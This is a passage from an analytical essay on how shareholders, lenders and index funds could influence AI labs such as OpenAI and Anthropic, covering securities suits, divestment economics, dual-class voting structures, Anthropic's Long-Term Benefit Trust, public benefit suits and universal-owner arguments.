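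The pension fund says investors learned the truth in January 2026, when Microsoft lost $357 billion of market value (Stanciuc, 2026, *Microsoft sued by shareholders over Azure slowdown and AI spending*). That was about a tenth of the company's value. The fund must show that the alleged lies caused some of this fall. Microsoft can argue that investors were reacting to other news, including its heavy spending and its disclosure that OpenAI accounted for 45% of future commercial business.

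The case is at an early stage. Investors had until 11 August to apply to lead it, and the court usually chooses the applicant with the largest losses. Microsoft would normally then ask the judge to dismiss the case. The fund generally can't demand Microsoft's internal documents until the judge rejects that request, so it has to allege fraud in detail using public information and accounts from former employees.

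Microsoft's annual report came out seven weeks later and didn't name the suit in its note on legal claims. Microsoft says there, in general terms, that it intends to defend itself vigorously and doesn't expect claims against it to have a material effect. It estimates that losses could reasonably exceed what it has set aside by about $400 million in total, less than two days' profit.

### Suits against OpenAI's suppliers

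Investors have also sued companies that build data centres for OpenAI. In January 2026 a carpenters' pension fund from Ohio sued Oracle on behalf of people who had bought some of the $18 billion of bonds it sold the previous September. Seven weeks after that sale, lenders were arranging another $38 billion for data centres that would serve OpenAI, and the bonds fell in value. The fund says Oracle told buyers it might need to borrow more when it already knew it would.

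Shareholders in CoreWeave, a cloud company that also supplies OpenAI, sued the same month. They say CoreWeave exaggerated its ability to meet demand and hid the risk of relying on an outside developer that was behind schedule. There appears to be no similar suit against SoftBank over its OpenAI investment.

In both suits, investors treat OpenAI as a financial risk. The Oracle bondholders object to how much Oracle borrowed for its OpenAI contract, and they would presumably object to the same borrowing if the customer were a bank.

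### Why these suits don't reach the lab's conduct

To win a typical securities-fraud case, investors must prove that the company made a false or misleading statement about something material, that it did so knowingly or recklessly, and that they lost money when the truth came out. Suppose OpenAI releases a model that helps criminals shut down a hospital, and Microsoft's shares fall. Microsoft's shareholders would have a fraud claim only if Microsoft had misled them, for example by saying that it tested every OpenAI model before selling it when it didn't.

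Courts tend to treat general statements, such as the one in Microsoft's annual report that the company is "committed to designing and deploying AI responsibly", as too vague for investors to rely on. Specific statements carry more legal risk, so a company's lawyers have a reason to keep them out of its disclosures. Investor lawsuits can therefore make those disclosures more accurate but also less informative.

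Shareholders who win in court get money but no change in how the company behaves. Much of the money comes from the company or its insurers, so existing shareholders partly pay for it. A pension fund that bought Microsoft shares in 2025 and still owns them would receive some of the money and also help pay for it.

A derivative suit against the directors can do more. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, shareholders sued Boeing's directors for failing to monitor safety. In a 2021 settlement, the directors' insurers paid the company $237.5 million, and Boeing agreed to appoint a director with aviation safety experience. Microsoft's shareholders might bring a similar suit if its board ignored clear warnings about an OpenAI model. But they would be suing over Microsoft's failure to act on another company's product, whereas Boeing's directors oversaw the company that built the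 plane.

### Selling the shares

Investors can respond much faster by selling. Microsoft's shares fell almost 4% in late trading on 29 October 2025, after it revealed the size of its OpenAI losses and said it would spend even more on AI, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft's stock falls on AI spending concerns* (2025). They fell again in January. Microsoft kept building anyway, and the value of its property and equipment rose from $205 billion to $313 billion in the year to June 2026. It might have built even more if its share price had held up.

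A company loses no money when one investor sells its shares to another, and a lower share price hurts it mainly when it issues new shares. Microsoft spent about $22 billion buying back shares in fiscal 2026 and received only $2 billion from issuing new ones, so a lower share price would make its buybacks cheaper.

In *The Impact of Impact Investing* (2021), Berk and van Binsbergen studied how a company's cost of capital changes when some investors refuse to own its shares on ethical grounds. The cost of capital is the return a company must offer to attract investors. If some investors sell, others have to hold more of the shares, and they want a slightly higher return for the extra risk. Berk and van Binsbergen found that the effect depends mainly on how much money these investors have, how much of the market they avoid, and how closely the avoided shares move with the rest of the market.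 They concluded that in practice the effect is too small to change companies' investment decisions.

A simplified version of their reasoning gives this formula:

increase in cost of capital ≈ R × f × s/(1 − s) × (1 − ρ²)

Here R is the extra return that investors demand for owning stocks instead of safe assets, f is the avoided companies' fraction of the market, s is the fraction of investors' money that avoids them, and ρ is the correlation between the avoided stocks and the rest of the market.

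Suppose investors with 10% of all invested money refuse to own AI companies that make up 20% of the market. If the market risk premium (R) is 6% and the correlation between those companies' returns and the rest of the market's (ρ) is 0.8, the companies' cost of capital rises by 6% × 0.2 × (0.1/0.9) × (1 − 0.8²), or about 0.05 percentage points. A company raising $10 billion would have to offer investors about $5 million more a year. To raise the cost of capital by one percentage point, investors with about 70% of all invested money would have to take part.

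This argument's main weakness is its assumption that other investors will readily buy whatever the protesters sell. Many won't, because index funds hold fixed proportions and other funds have rules about what they can own. Gabaix and Koijen's *In Search of the Origins of Financial Fluctuations* (2021) estimates that moving $1 from bonds into shares raises the total value of the stock market by about $5, far more than standard models predict. That estimate is for the whole market, and investors probably swap one company's shares for another's more easily than they swap bonds for shares. Still, it suggests the effect of divestment could be several times larger than the formula implies. In the example above, an effect ten times larger would still be only half a percentage point.

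Edmans, Levit and Schneemeier make a different objection in *Socially Responsible Divestment* (2022). If investors avoid an entire industry whatever its companies do, no company has a reason to improve. Owning the companies that behave best in a harmful industry can work better, they argue, because managers can then raise their share price by reforming. A fund could apply this to the listed partners by holding more shares in those that publish how they test a lab's models before selling them. The fund would need clear standards and a lot of money, but managers would know what they had to do.

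Berk and van Binsbergen advise investors to keep their shares and use their votes. That works at Microsoft, but investors' main leverage over OpenAI is still the threat to refuse new money.

If investors only insist on a lower price, OpenAI has to give up little extra equity. When it cut its valuation from $1.5 trillion to $1.25 trillion in autumn 2026, the stake needed to raise $20 billion rose from about 1.3% of the company to about 1.6%.

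### Refusing to lend

Lenders could put more pressure on some of OpenAI's suppliers than shareholders can, because those suppliers have to borrow before they can build. Microsoft isn't vulnerable in this way. In June 2026 it had the highest possible credit rating, and the $46 billion it owed on its bonds was about a third of its annual profit.

Microsoft also relies on other companies' borrowing. It has agreed to $329 billion of leases that haven't started, mostly for data centres, whose owners will often need loans to build them. Microsoft warns in its annual report that changes in credit markets or in investors' mood could raise its costs or limit its plans.

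CoreWeave is much more exposed. In July 2025 it borrowed $2.6 billion to buy equipment for its contract with OpenAI, at four percentage points above the benchmark interest rate. Those four points add $104 million a year in interest, so lenders were already charging heavily for the risk. If they had doubted that OpenAI would pay its bills, they might not have lent at all.

In December 2025, the Financial Times reported that Blue Owl, an investment firm that had funded several of Oracle's data centres, would not back a $10 billion project in Michigan meant to serve OpenAI. Lenders had reportedly asked for stricter terms because they were worried about how much companies were spending on AI. Oracle's shares fell about 5% that day. Oracle said that the developer had chosen another partner and that the project was on schedule.

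If Oracle is right, Blue Owl's absence made little difference to OpenAI, because someone else was willing to pay. Lenders could slow OpenAI down only if many of them became nervous at once. Even then, they would be worried about repayment, so OpenAI could reassure them by finding more customers, without making its models any safer.

Banks sometimes set conditions that aren't about repayment. Since 2003, many have signed the Equator Principles, under which they agree to finance large projects such as dams and mines only if the borrower manages the environmental and social risks. Banks could use the same approach to limit a data centre's pollution or water use, because the borrower controls the building. They would find it harder to require safety tests of the models that run there, since borrowers such as Oracle and CoreWeave don't control how OpenAI tests its models. The banks would have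 to ask the builder to put the requirement in its contract with OpenAI, and OpenAI could instead choose a builder whose banks hadn't asked for it.

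## What changes when a lab joins the stock market

Partners, lenders and the partners' shareholders can influence OpenAI only indirectly. Two of its competitors, Anthropic and SpaceX (which contains xAI), went public in 2026. Listing gave investors more information and new grounds to sue. But on ordinary matters, the founders of each company can outvote all outside shareholders if they vote together. This suggests that private status was not the main barrier to investors' influence.

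### What a listing adds

Before Anthropic listed, it normally showed its accounts only to some of its investors. Now anyone can read its quarterly figures and audited annual accounts. WJLTA's *The LLM Public Offering* (March 2026) predicted that a lab's listing documents would also reveal its contracts with cloud and chip suppliers, which no private funding round had required. Anthropic published several of these contracts, with some figures blacked out.

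A company that joins the stock market must also describe the risks of its business. Anthropic's warnings include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Companies tend to list every risk they can think of because disclosing a risk helps them in court, so the warning is weak evidence of how likely Anthropic thinks a catastrophe is.

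The prospectus is more informative about the company's plans. As Mowshowitz reads it, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but won't slow its development unless the whole industry does, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to use AI to build better AI. An investor who wants Anthropic to slow down on its own now knows that this would contradict its published business plan.

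Anthropic also became liable for mistakes in these documents. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares in the offering can sue if the registration statement was materially false or misleading, and they don't have to prove that the company knew it was. Suppose Anthropic had falsely written that it tests every model for hacking ability before release. If the shares had fallen from $83 to $70 by the time buyers sued, they could claim up to $13 a share, though Anthropic could try to show that something else caused the fall. OpenAI's private investors would usually have to prove that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly.

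Listed companies must hold annual meetings, and Nasdaq's rules appear to give Anthropic until the end of 2027 to hold its first. Few investors who buy in the IPO will be able to submit a proposal for that meeting, because Rule 14a-8 requires even someone with $25,000 of shares to have held them for a year. An investor who bought $2,000 of shares on the first day of trading must wait until November 2029 to submit one, and may never be able to if the SEC rescinds the rule before then.

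Finally, the lab gets a public share price. Anthropic's shares closed at $88.91 on their second day, according to Zinner. A fall in the price would hurt employees who own shares, and employees have had more leverage over labs than investors.

### Who would win a vote at Anthropic

Anthropic has five classes of share, and the public can buy only one of them.

| Class | Main holders | Claim on profits | Votes |
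|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | Yes | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote |
| F (one share) | A company owned by seven co-founders | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects and removes four of the seven directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Certain limited matters only |
| N | Business partners, and Anthropic's own Public Benefit Fund | Yes | None, except where the law requires |

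The general vote covers shareholder proposals and the three board seats that the trust doesn't fill. Two of those seats belong to Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the president. Suppose every Class A share went against the founders' Class F share at the first annual meeting:

| Decision | Class F | Class A | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the three general seats | 50.1% | 49.9% | The founders' candidate wins |
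| Each of the four trust seats | No vote | No vote | The trust decides |
| An ordinary resolution, such as a request for a safety report | 50.1% | 49.9% | The founders defeat it |

Anthropic can't weaken the founders' position by issuing more Class A shares, because the Class F share always carries 50.1% of the vote. In its prospectus, the company tells Class A buyers that they generally can't affect the outcome of any vote "regardless of how they vote".

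A unanimous Class A vote against the founders is unrealistic, because the founders also own Class A shares, about 240 million each according to Lichtenberg. Together they hold roughly 1.7 billion, more than the 1.127 billion that Anthropic (2026) reported selling to the public. The shares sold in the IPO are about 6% of the company and probably carry around 5% of the general vote.

Outside shareholders could win a vote if the founders disagreed with one another. *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) points out that any four of the seven founders can decide how to vote the Class F share. If no four agree, its votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so a proposal with 60% support among Class A votes would also get 60% of the Class F votes and pass. But the founders left OpenAI together in 2020 and have stayed together since, so a pension fund can't count on them disagreeing.

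The founders' extra votes can also expire, because the Class F share lapses if fewer than three of the seven founders are members of the company that holds it for a period of 90 days. A founder can lose membership by quitting Anthropic, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for cause, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report. Giving shares away is less of a threat. Lichtenberg writes that founders could donate 98% of their shares and keep control.

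Class A holders would then decide the general vote themselves, but the trust would still choose most of the board. Anthropic would also switch to three-year terms for directors, with about a third of the board up for election each year. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, another reprinted Reuters report, notes that most large US companies have moved towards electing every director annually.

Anthropic's outside investors had a firmer place on its board while it was private. Under the earlier charter, holders of voting preferred shares elected one director, Yasmin Razavi, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). Anthropic had created that seat to give its investors a voice. The founders had no extra votes then. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported, citing two unnamed sources, that the company was preparing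 to add them partly to protect its leaders from shareholder pressure. After the IPO, the founders can use their 50.1% to decide all three seats outside the trust's control. Listing gave millions of people the chance to buy a vote, but it also appears to have removed the one seat that investors could fill without the founders.

### The trust, and who can overrule it

Anthropic designed the Long-Term Benefit Trust to make most of its directors answer to someone with no financial stake in the company. The trust has a legal duty to make Anthropic balance shareholders' interests against those of the public, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. It has elected a majority of the board since February 2026, though Zinner notes that one of those four seats requires further approval.

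One of the five trustee positions was vacant when Anthropic completed its prospectus. The trustees fill these positions themselves by majority vote, for one-year terms that they can renew without limit. Before choosing someone, they must notify the board's nominating committee, which includes Daniela Amodei. Nasdaq requires most companies to keep executives off this committee, but Anthropic is exempt because it is a controlled company, meaning that one person or group holds most of the votes for its directors.

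Anthropic's trustees can choose directors who take safety seriously, remove directors who don't, and offer advice. The company must also warn them in advance of certain major actions, which gives them time to act through those directors. They don't approve models, and Anthropic's prospectus rules out any role for them in daily management or in setting strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026).

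The current trustees are a global health executive, a national security expert, a former head of the US central bank and a physicist. The original five included Paul Christiano, who founded an AI safety research group. Mowshowitz thinks the trust now looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety one. An investor worried about safety could still reasonably write to the trustees, because they choose most of the board, or to Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, the two directors on the board's safety and risk committee. Neither the trustees nor these two directors depend on Class A votes for their seats.

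It is harder to establish who can overrule the trust. As Anthropic described it in 2023, the arrangement had a "failsafe" that let very large majorities of shareholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The required majorities were to rise as the trust gained power. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), this was one of three ways to make changes, and the other two needed the trustees' agreement. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* quotes an older version of the charter in which one way to reach the required majority was to win 85% of the general voting power.

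By September 2026, Anthropic's charter contained no such override of the trust, according to loops, who concluded that it must be in the trust's own agreement, which was still private. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, published a month later, as letting the founders and Anthropic's employees overrule the trust together. The employees would presumably do so through their Class E shares, which vote only on specified protections.

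If an 85% rule still applied to the new share classes, the founders would need about 70% of Class A votes as well as their own 50.1%. Outside shareholders could then protect the trust by withholding their support, though they could not remove it by themselves. If employees now supply the second approval instead, outside shareholders may have no part in the decision. An investor who values the trust would need to know which rule applies, because it determines whether buying Class A shares helps preserve the trust.

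Some investors would like to be able to remove the guardian of a lab's mission. In a Harvard paper reported by Fortune (2026), Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter compare Anthropic and OpenAI with Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker whose independent board fought its owner, Unilever, over the brand's political positions. All three companies gave such a guardian the power to override investors. Fortune counts one of them as a spectacular failure and another, OpenAI in November 2023, as a near-collapse. Three cases can't show much about how such guardians usually perform, but the investors' concern is reasonable. A trustee who makes an expensive mistake loses no money, and shareholders can't vote that trustee out.

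### How SpaceX limits its shareholders

Elon Musk, SpaceX's founder, has much more power over his company than any of Anthropic's founders has over theirs. He holds about 42% of SpaceX's equity but more than 80% of the votes, according to *The Governance of Dual Class Firms* (2026). His Class B shares carry ten votes each, while the Class A shares owned by the public carry one.

According to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, Musk can elect a majority of the board as long as he holds most of the Class B votes, and the remaining directors as long as he holds most of the combined votes. Even if every other shareholder opposed him, he would win every seat and every ordinary resolution by at least four to one. No trust chooses any directors. Only Class B holders can remove Musk as chief executive or chairman, so he can't be removed without his consent while he holds most of their votes.

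SpaceX moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas in 2024, and Texas law lets companies make it harder for shareholders to act. To submit a proposal, shareholders must own at least $1 million of stock or 3% of the company, according to Particle News' *SpaceX IPO filing locks in Musk’s control and curbs shareholder rights*. Most pension funds could meet the $1 million threshold, but Judith Porter could not have with her ten Berkshire Hathaway shares. The SEC's Rule 14a-8 sets a far lower threshold, and it isn't clear which would prevail in a dispute. If the SEC rescinds its rule, only the Texas threshold will remain.

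Texas also lets a company require shareholders to own up to 3% of its shares before they bring a derivative suit. Deminor's *How SpaceX’s IPO Locks the Courthouse Door on Shareholders* calculates that 3% of SpaceX would be worth about $53 billion at its IPO valuation of $1.77 trillion. Deminor makes money from investor lawsuits, but its arithmetic is right. A group of pension fund officials thought only Musk would be likely to own enough. The suit that made Boeing appoint a director with safety experience would be almost impossible to bring under such a rule.

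SpaceX's bylaws also change the rules for fraud claims. A dispute may go to arbitration, the Texas Business Court or another court, depending on the circumstances. In each, shareholders generally have to claim individually unless they are suing on the company's behalf, and they give up the right to a jury. Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX becomes the first major IPO issuer* (2026) argues that the ban on class actions may matter more in practice than compulsory arbitration.

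Suppose SpaceX concealed a serious accident involving an xAI model, and its shares fell 10% when the news came out. A saver with $10,000 of shares would lose $1,000, far less than a lawyer would cost. In a class action, one lawyer can represent millions of such shareholders. Under SpaceX's bylaws, most of them would get nothing, while a pension fund that lost $200 million could still afford to sue on its own.

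The bylaws also require that if shareholders file more than three similar claims within three years, all but the first must wait, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions*. The first result sets a benchmark for the value of the other claims but doesn't bind them. The drawback for SpaceX is that it can't settle with every shareholder at once, as it could in a class action.

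Investors objected before SpaceX's IPO. The Council of Institutional Investors wrote to the company on 9 June to defend one vote per share, a principle it has supported since 1985 (CII, 2026). According to the National Law Review, SOC Investment Group, another shareholder organisation, warned that the company's terms would remove "seemingly all of the accountability mechanisms" that investors associate with corporate governance. SpaceX went ahead and raised more than $85 billion, including money from the extra shares its underwriters bought.

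The usual argument for limiting class actions is that they are expensive and that shareholders partly fund their own compensation. Individual claims don't solve the second problem, because the company still pays any shareholder who wins. Another defence, which Intelligize's *SpaceX Goes Where No Issuer Has Gone Before* attributes to the Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine, is that SpaceX's investors are partly buying Musk's willingness to ignore convention. This helps explain why they accepted the terms, but it is weaker evidence that the terms are good for them.

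There is some evidence that investors do well under founder control. Technology companies that have gone public since 1980 with more than one class of share beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, according to data from the finance professor Jay Ritter that Lichtenberg reports. Those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. But founders of the most promising companies are probably best able to insist on extra votes, so the votes may not have caused the difference.

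Shareholders may be unable to make a company act even after it is listed. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta's votes, and for years the company resisted shareholders who raised concerns about children's safety at its annual meetings. Those concerns turned out to be justified, and in August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve such concerns.

No court appears to have ruled on whether SpaceX's bylaws are valid. The SEC changed its policy in 2025 so that mandatory arbitration would no longer delay a company's listing, but that doesn't determine what Texas and federal courts will allow. Anthropic and OpenAI probably couldn't adopt similar bylaws without reincorporating outside Delaware, which since 2025 has required companies to let shareholders bring such claims in at least one Delaware court.

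### Suing over the public benefit

Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, so their directors have a duty to balance profit with other interests. Only shareholders can sue directors for failing to do this. Someone harmed by a model can't, unless they own enough shares.

Shareholders who sue under Section 367 of Delaware's corporate law must own, individually or together, at least 2% of the company's outstanding shares on the day they file. If the company's shares are listed on a national exchange, they need only 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

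The 2% stake in OpenAI needed to sue was worth about $17 billion at the March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, and is worth $25 billion at the latest valuation. Microsoft and SoftBank own enough, but Amazon's first $15 billion bought slightly too little. The wealthy individuals who invested more than $3 billion in OpenAI through their banks would fall short even if they combined their stakes and owned the shares directly.

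A 2% stake in Anthropic would be worth about $30 billion, but because the company is listed, a stake of $2 million, or about 24,000 shares at the IPO price, is enough. Almost any pension fund can afford that, and a few hundred savers could reach it together. This may be the largest gain in rights that the listing brought to investors concerned about safety, and the founders can't use their 50.1% to block it.

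Shareholders who sue directors may still find it hard to win. Delaware law treats directors as having met their duty if their decision was informed and disinterested and a person of ordinary, sound judgement could have approved it. Suppose Anthropic's board read a report that a new model might help people build weapons, discussed it for an hour and approved the release. A court would probably side with the board, even if most experts thought the decision was wrong. Shareholders would have a better case if the directors had never asked about the risk, or if someone had hidden the report from them.

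A successful suit would be more likely to result in a court order than in damages. A court could declare that the board had failed in its duty, or block a decision until the directors had properly considered it. The law largely protects directors from paying damages for an honest failure to balance these interests, unless the company's charter provides otherwise. An order could help if it came before a model was released, but one that has been available for a year can't easily be withdrawn. If the suit survived the first attempt to dismiss it, the shareholders could also demand internal documents that they couldn't get under Section 220.

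Investors who think Anthropic is too careful have the same right to sue. Its directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests along with others, so an investor with $2 million of stock could sue over a costly delay. The court would judge the directors by the same lenient standard, and Anthropic has warned buyers that it may make decisions that hurt their returns. Delaware's courts have hardly tested the directors' duty in either kind of case.

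### Why index funds can't stay away

Investors in private labs have the most influence before they invest. Index funds lose this advantage when a lab goes public, because they promise customers the return of a particular index and so have to own roughly what is in it.

An index provider decides when a newly listed company joins its index, and usually weights the company by the value of its tradable shares. Suppose index funds together hold 20% of the tradable shares of every company in an index. If a lab with $100 billion of tradable shares joins, the funds need to buy about $20 billion of them, whatever their managers think of the lab's share classes or safety tests. A manager who refused would break the fund's promise to track the index, and customers would trail the index if the lab's shares outperformed it.

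The lab knows that index funds will buy its shares, so they couldn't credibly threaten to stay away. They mostly buy from other investors after the listing, not from the lab, but the expectation that they will buy supports the price at which the lab first sells. Active managers can refuse to buy, but leaving out a company worth more than $1 trillion is risky because many of their clients compare them with an index.

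Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (June 2026) pointed out that SpaceX would list before its competitors, so its listing would show how new rules for admitting companies to indexes work in practice. If such rules bring large companies in sooner, index funds must buy a lab's shares before they have seen how it treats its shareholders.

These investors have more influence over the index provider. In 2017, after the social media company Snap sold the public shares with no votes, S&P stopped admitting companies with several share classes to its main US indexes. It reversed the policy in 2023. A similar ban today could deprive a lab of some of its guaranteed buyers, so the lab might offer better voting terms to avoid it. But leaving out several of the country's most valuable companies would make the provider's index less representative, and clients might switch to a competitor's. A single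 pension fund can more simply ask its manager to track an index that excludes a particular lab.

Index funds can still vote the shares they have to buy. Their votes help decide board elections at Microsoft, but at SpaceX and Anthropic they mostly let a fund record its disagreement.

### What to expect from OpenAI

OpenAI has announced little about its listing except that it has filed confidentially and expects to be ready in 2027. It hasn't said which shares it will sell or what voting rights they will carry, but the OpenAI Foundation's sole power to appoint directors strongly suggests that public shareholders won't elect the board.

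Unless that changes, OpenAI's public shareholders will have even less say over the board than Anthropic's. Anthropic's Class A holders can vote for three directors, and would decide those seats if the founders left. OpenAI's shareholders would have only their limited power to remove directors.

OpenAI's shareholders would gain most of the other rights that came with Anthropic's listing. Once the shares started trading, the minimum holding needed to bring a public benefit suit would fall from about $25 billion to $2 million. The company would also have to publish its accounts and major contracts. Under US rules, a company that files confidentially must publish its filing at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors. A fund will therefore have only a few weeks to object to the voting terms before OpenAI sells the shares.

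## Whether investor pressure would make labs safer

If OpenAI's future shareholders got real voting power, they could use it to demand faster releases instead of more testing. More investor influence would make labs safer only if investors wanted safety enough to give up some profit.

The best reason to think they might is that the biggest investors own a bit of everything. An index fund that owns part of Microsoft also owns part of the banks, airlines and hospital chains that a dangerous OpenAI model could damage. Academics call such investors universal owners. The argument that their influence would make labs safer has five premises:

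1. Diversified owners bear much of the harm that one lab does to other companies.
2. They can tell safe conduct from unsafe conduct.
3. Their fund managers have a reason to act and are legally free to do so.
4. Listed partners would pass the pressure on to the lab.
5. The lab would become safer, and wouldn't simply lose ground to a less careful competitor.

### Who bears the harm

Gordon (2022), in *Systematic Stewardship*, starts from standard portfolio theory. A fund that owns both Burger King and McDonald's loses little when one takes customers from the other, but diversification can't protect it from systematic risk, which affects most companies at once. Gordon therefore argues that index funds should use their votes mainly to reduce systematic risk. For example, if some shareholders want a very large bank to take bigger risks, an index fund should consider voting against them even if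 the bank's own shares would probably rise, because the bank's collapse could reduce the value of everything else the fund owns.

Condon (2021), in *Externalities and the Common Owner*, quantified a similar argument about climate change. Suppose BlackRock, the world's largest fund manager, made Exxon and Chevron cut their emissions by 40%, and the two companies' shares fell by 20%. BlackRock would lose $6.3 billion on those shares. Condon used a standard model of the climate and the economy to estimate that the cuts would spare BlackRock's portfolio $9.7 billion of damage, leaving it $3.4 billion better off.

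In one respect an AI lab is more like Gordon's bank than Condon's oil companies. No single oil company can cause a climate disaster, as Gordon acknowledges, but a single lab might release a model that criminals use to shut down payment systems across a continent.

Some investors have begun to think about AI this way. Federated Hermes' *Stewardship 2026 Outlook* (2025) names AI as one of the main challenges and opportunities for the coming year, and argues that universal owners should care about how the whole economy does as well as how their funds compare with others. A guide from ICCR (2025), a group of mostly religious investors, urges pension funds to make their managers consider risks to the whole portfolio, though the examples in its introduction are climate change, inequality and health care.

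But many harms that people care about barely affect a portfolio's value. *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy* (Tallarita, 2023) points out that index funds lose money when large companies are harmed, but not when consumers or small firms are. The funds also own little in poorer countries. India, Africa, the Middle East and Latin America have 52% of the world's people but provide only 8% of the revenue of the companies in BlackRock's 30 largest exchange-traded funds. If a model helped fraudsters empty millions of bank accounts in India, the funds might lose very little. If it put millions of Americans out of work, company profits might even rise.

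A calculation based only on portfolio value understates the harm of the worst outcomes the most, because a fund can't lose more than everything it owns. By that measure, human extinction is no worse than a stock market that falls to zero and stays there.

Index funds also have a large financial stake in AI's success. Seven large companies heavily exposed to AI make up about 35% of the S&P 500, up from 12% a decade ago, according to UAO Research's *What a Universal Owner Actually Owns When It Owns AI* (2026). Anything that slows the whole industry would immediately cost an index fund money, in exchange for protection against a disaster that may never happen.

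Jill Fisch, another law professor, raised a more technical objection in comments on an early version of Gordon's paper (Fisch 2020). She noted that investors already get paid for bearing systematic risk, because risky shares are cheaper and so return more on average. If a safer lab made the whole market less risky, people who already owned shares would gain as prices rose, but a young saver who planned to keep buying shares for 30 years would pay those higher prices. This weakens Gordon's argument when the risk is ordinary market swings. It weakens it less when the risk is a disaster that permanently destroys part of the economy, since the young saver would be poorer too.

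Tallarita's objection that investors heavily discount distant benefits is much weaker for AI than for climate change. He calculates that an index fund owning 1% of the world economy would have paid up to $809 million in 2023 for a $1 trillion benefit in 2150 if it discounted the future at 2% a year, but only $2 million at 7%, which is closer to the rate that stock markets use. If an AI disaster could happen within ten years, discounting matters far less, because even at 7% a loss ten years away still counts for about half its size.

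### Judging what is safe

An investor who wants an oil company to pollute less can measure its emissions in tonnes. A lab's safety has no comparable unit. A lab that reports more dangerous behaviour in its models than its competitors do may have more dangerous models, or it may just have looked harder for the behaviour.

Gordon doubts that index funds understand individual businesses well enough to improve them. He recommends "rational reticence", in which specialist investors draft proposals and index funds vote on them. He also wants funds to support disclosure, which helps everyone judge the risks. That approach suits AI, but it needs specialists, and there may not be many yet. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Role of Investors in AI Governance* (2026) drew on roundtables with 62 institutional investors from 12 countries because little work on AI governance had considered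 what investors could do. Most participants worked in stewardship teams for listed shares, so they presumably know far more about questioning boards than about testing models.

How much a fund needs to know depends on what it asks for. *Systemic Stewardship with Tradeoffs* (Kahan and Rock, 2023) points out that if a measure costs a company nothing, investors need to know only that it reduces harm, not by how much. Few safety measures are free, but some are cheap for a lab worth $1 trillion. A fund can be fairly confident that a lab becomes safer by protecting its models from theft, reporting serious incidents promptly and letting outside evaluators in. But it can't judge whether a particular model needs another three months of testing, because it would have to weigh a large cost against a risk that even the lab's own researchers may disagree about.

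### Why fund managers might not act

BlackRock and Vanguard mostly manage other people's money, so they benefit from a rise in its value only through their fees. If BlackRock charged 0.05% a year, the $3.4 billion gain in Condon's example would bring it $1.7 million a year. To get that, BlackRock would have to pay for the campaign and risk annoying politicians and corporate clients, while its competitors' customers would get the same benefits for free. Condon acknowledges that scholars such as Lucian Bebchuk usually describe diversified investors as poor monitors of companies.

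Large managers also run many funds with different interests. Tallarita examined the 20 index funds with the largest holdings in Exxon at the three biggest managers, and estimated that many would lose money from a climate measure that hurt oil companies but helped the market as a whole. A manager that pressed labs to slow down would have the same problem with its technology funds, since it owes loyalty to their customers too. A pension fund is in a better position because, as Condon notes, it usually pays all its members from a single pool of money.

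The legal dispute is about whether investors can ask one company to lose money for the good of the others they own. Kahan and Rock argue that under corporate law directors are supposed to serve their own company, so investors who openly asked for such a sacrifice would invite lawsuits, and the legal risk would grow with their success. Kahan and Rock expect fund managers to avoid this by acting alone and presenting every request as good for the company concerned.

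Gordon replies that shareholders without control can vote however they like. Fund managers already impose general rules, such as annual elections for directors, that probably don't suit every company. In a later response to Kahan and Rock, Gordon (2023) argues that directors can accommodate diversified investors because courts already let them favour a controlling shareholder to some extent. The oil company Sinclair, for instance, made a subsidiary pay out so much in dividends that it ran short of money for exploration, and Delaware's Supreme Court allowed this because the minority shareholders received their share of the dividends too.

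He seems to be right about votes, but the position of directors is less certain. The question about directors is easier for Anthropic and OpenAI than for Microsoft, because the first two are public benefit corporations, whose directors must consider people outside the company.

### What a fund and a partner would each want

Suppose a fund owns 5% of every listed company. One of those companies, worth $4 trillion, is a private lab's partner and owns 25% of it. The lab can release a new model now or test it for another three months. Releasing it now would make the lab worth $40 billion more. The partner's stake would gain $10 billion, and the fund's 5% share of that gain would be $500 million.

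Releasing the model now also adds a small chance of an accident that would cut the value of every listed company by 10%. If the market is worth $60 trillion, the accident would cost the fund $300 billion and the partner $400 billion.

| Extra chance of an accident | Partner's expected loss (gain: $10 billion) | Fund's expected loss (gain: $0.5 billion) | Who wants to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $0.4 billion | $0.3 billion | Neither |
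| 1% | $4 billion | $3 billion | The fund only |
| 3% | $12 billion | $9 billion | Both |

The fund would prefer to wait if the extra chance of an accident was above about 0.17% (1 in 600), and the partner only if it was above 2.5% (1 in 40). The fund is more cautious because it owns part of everything the accident would damage, while the partner gets a large share of the reward and suffers only its own part of the harm. The fund's size doesn't affect its threshold, so a fund that owned 0.05% of every company would make the same choice, though it would have less reason to spend money on a campaign.

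At any risk between those two thresholds, the fund is asking the partner's directors to give up money for the benefit of other companies, and they could reasonably refuse. The fund would do better to show them how an accident could hurt the partner itself, for example through lawsuits, new regulation or customers leaving its cloud service. If the partner expected to lose $1 trillion in an accident instead of $400 billion, its threshold would fall to 1%.

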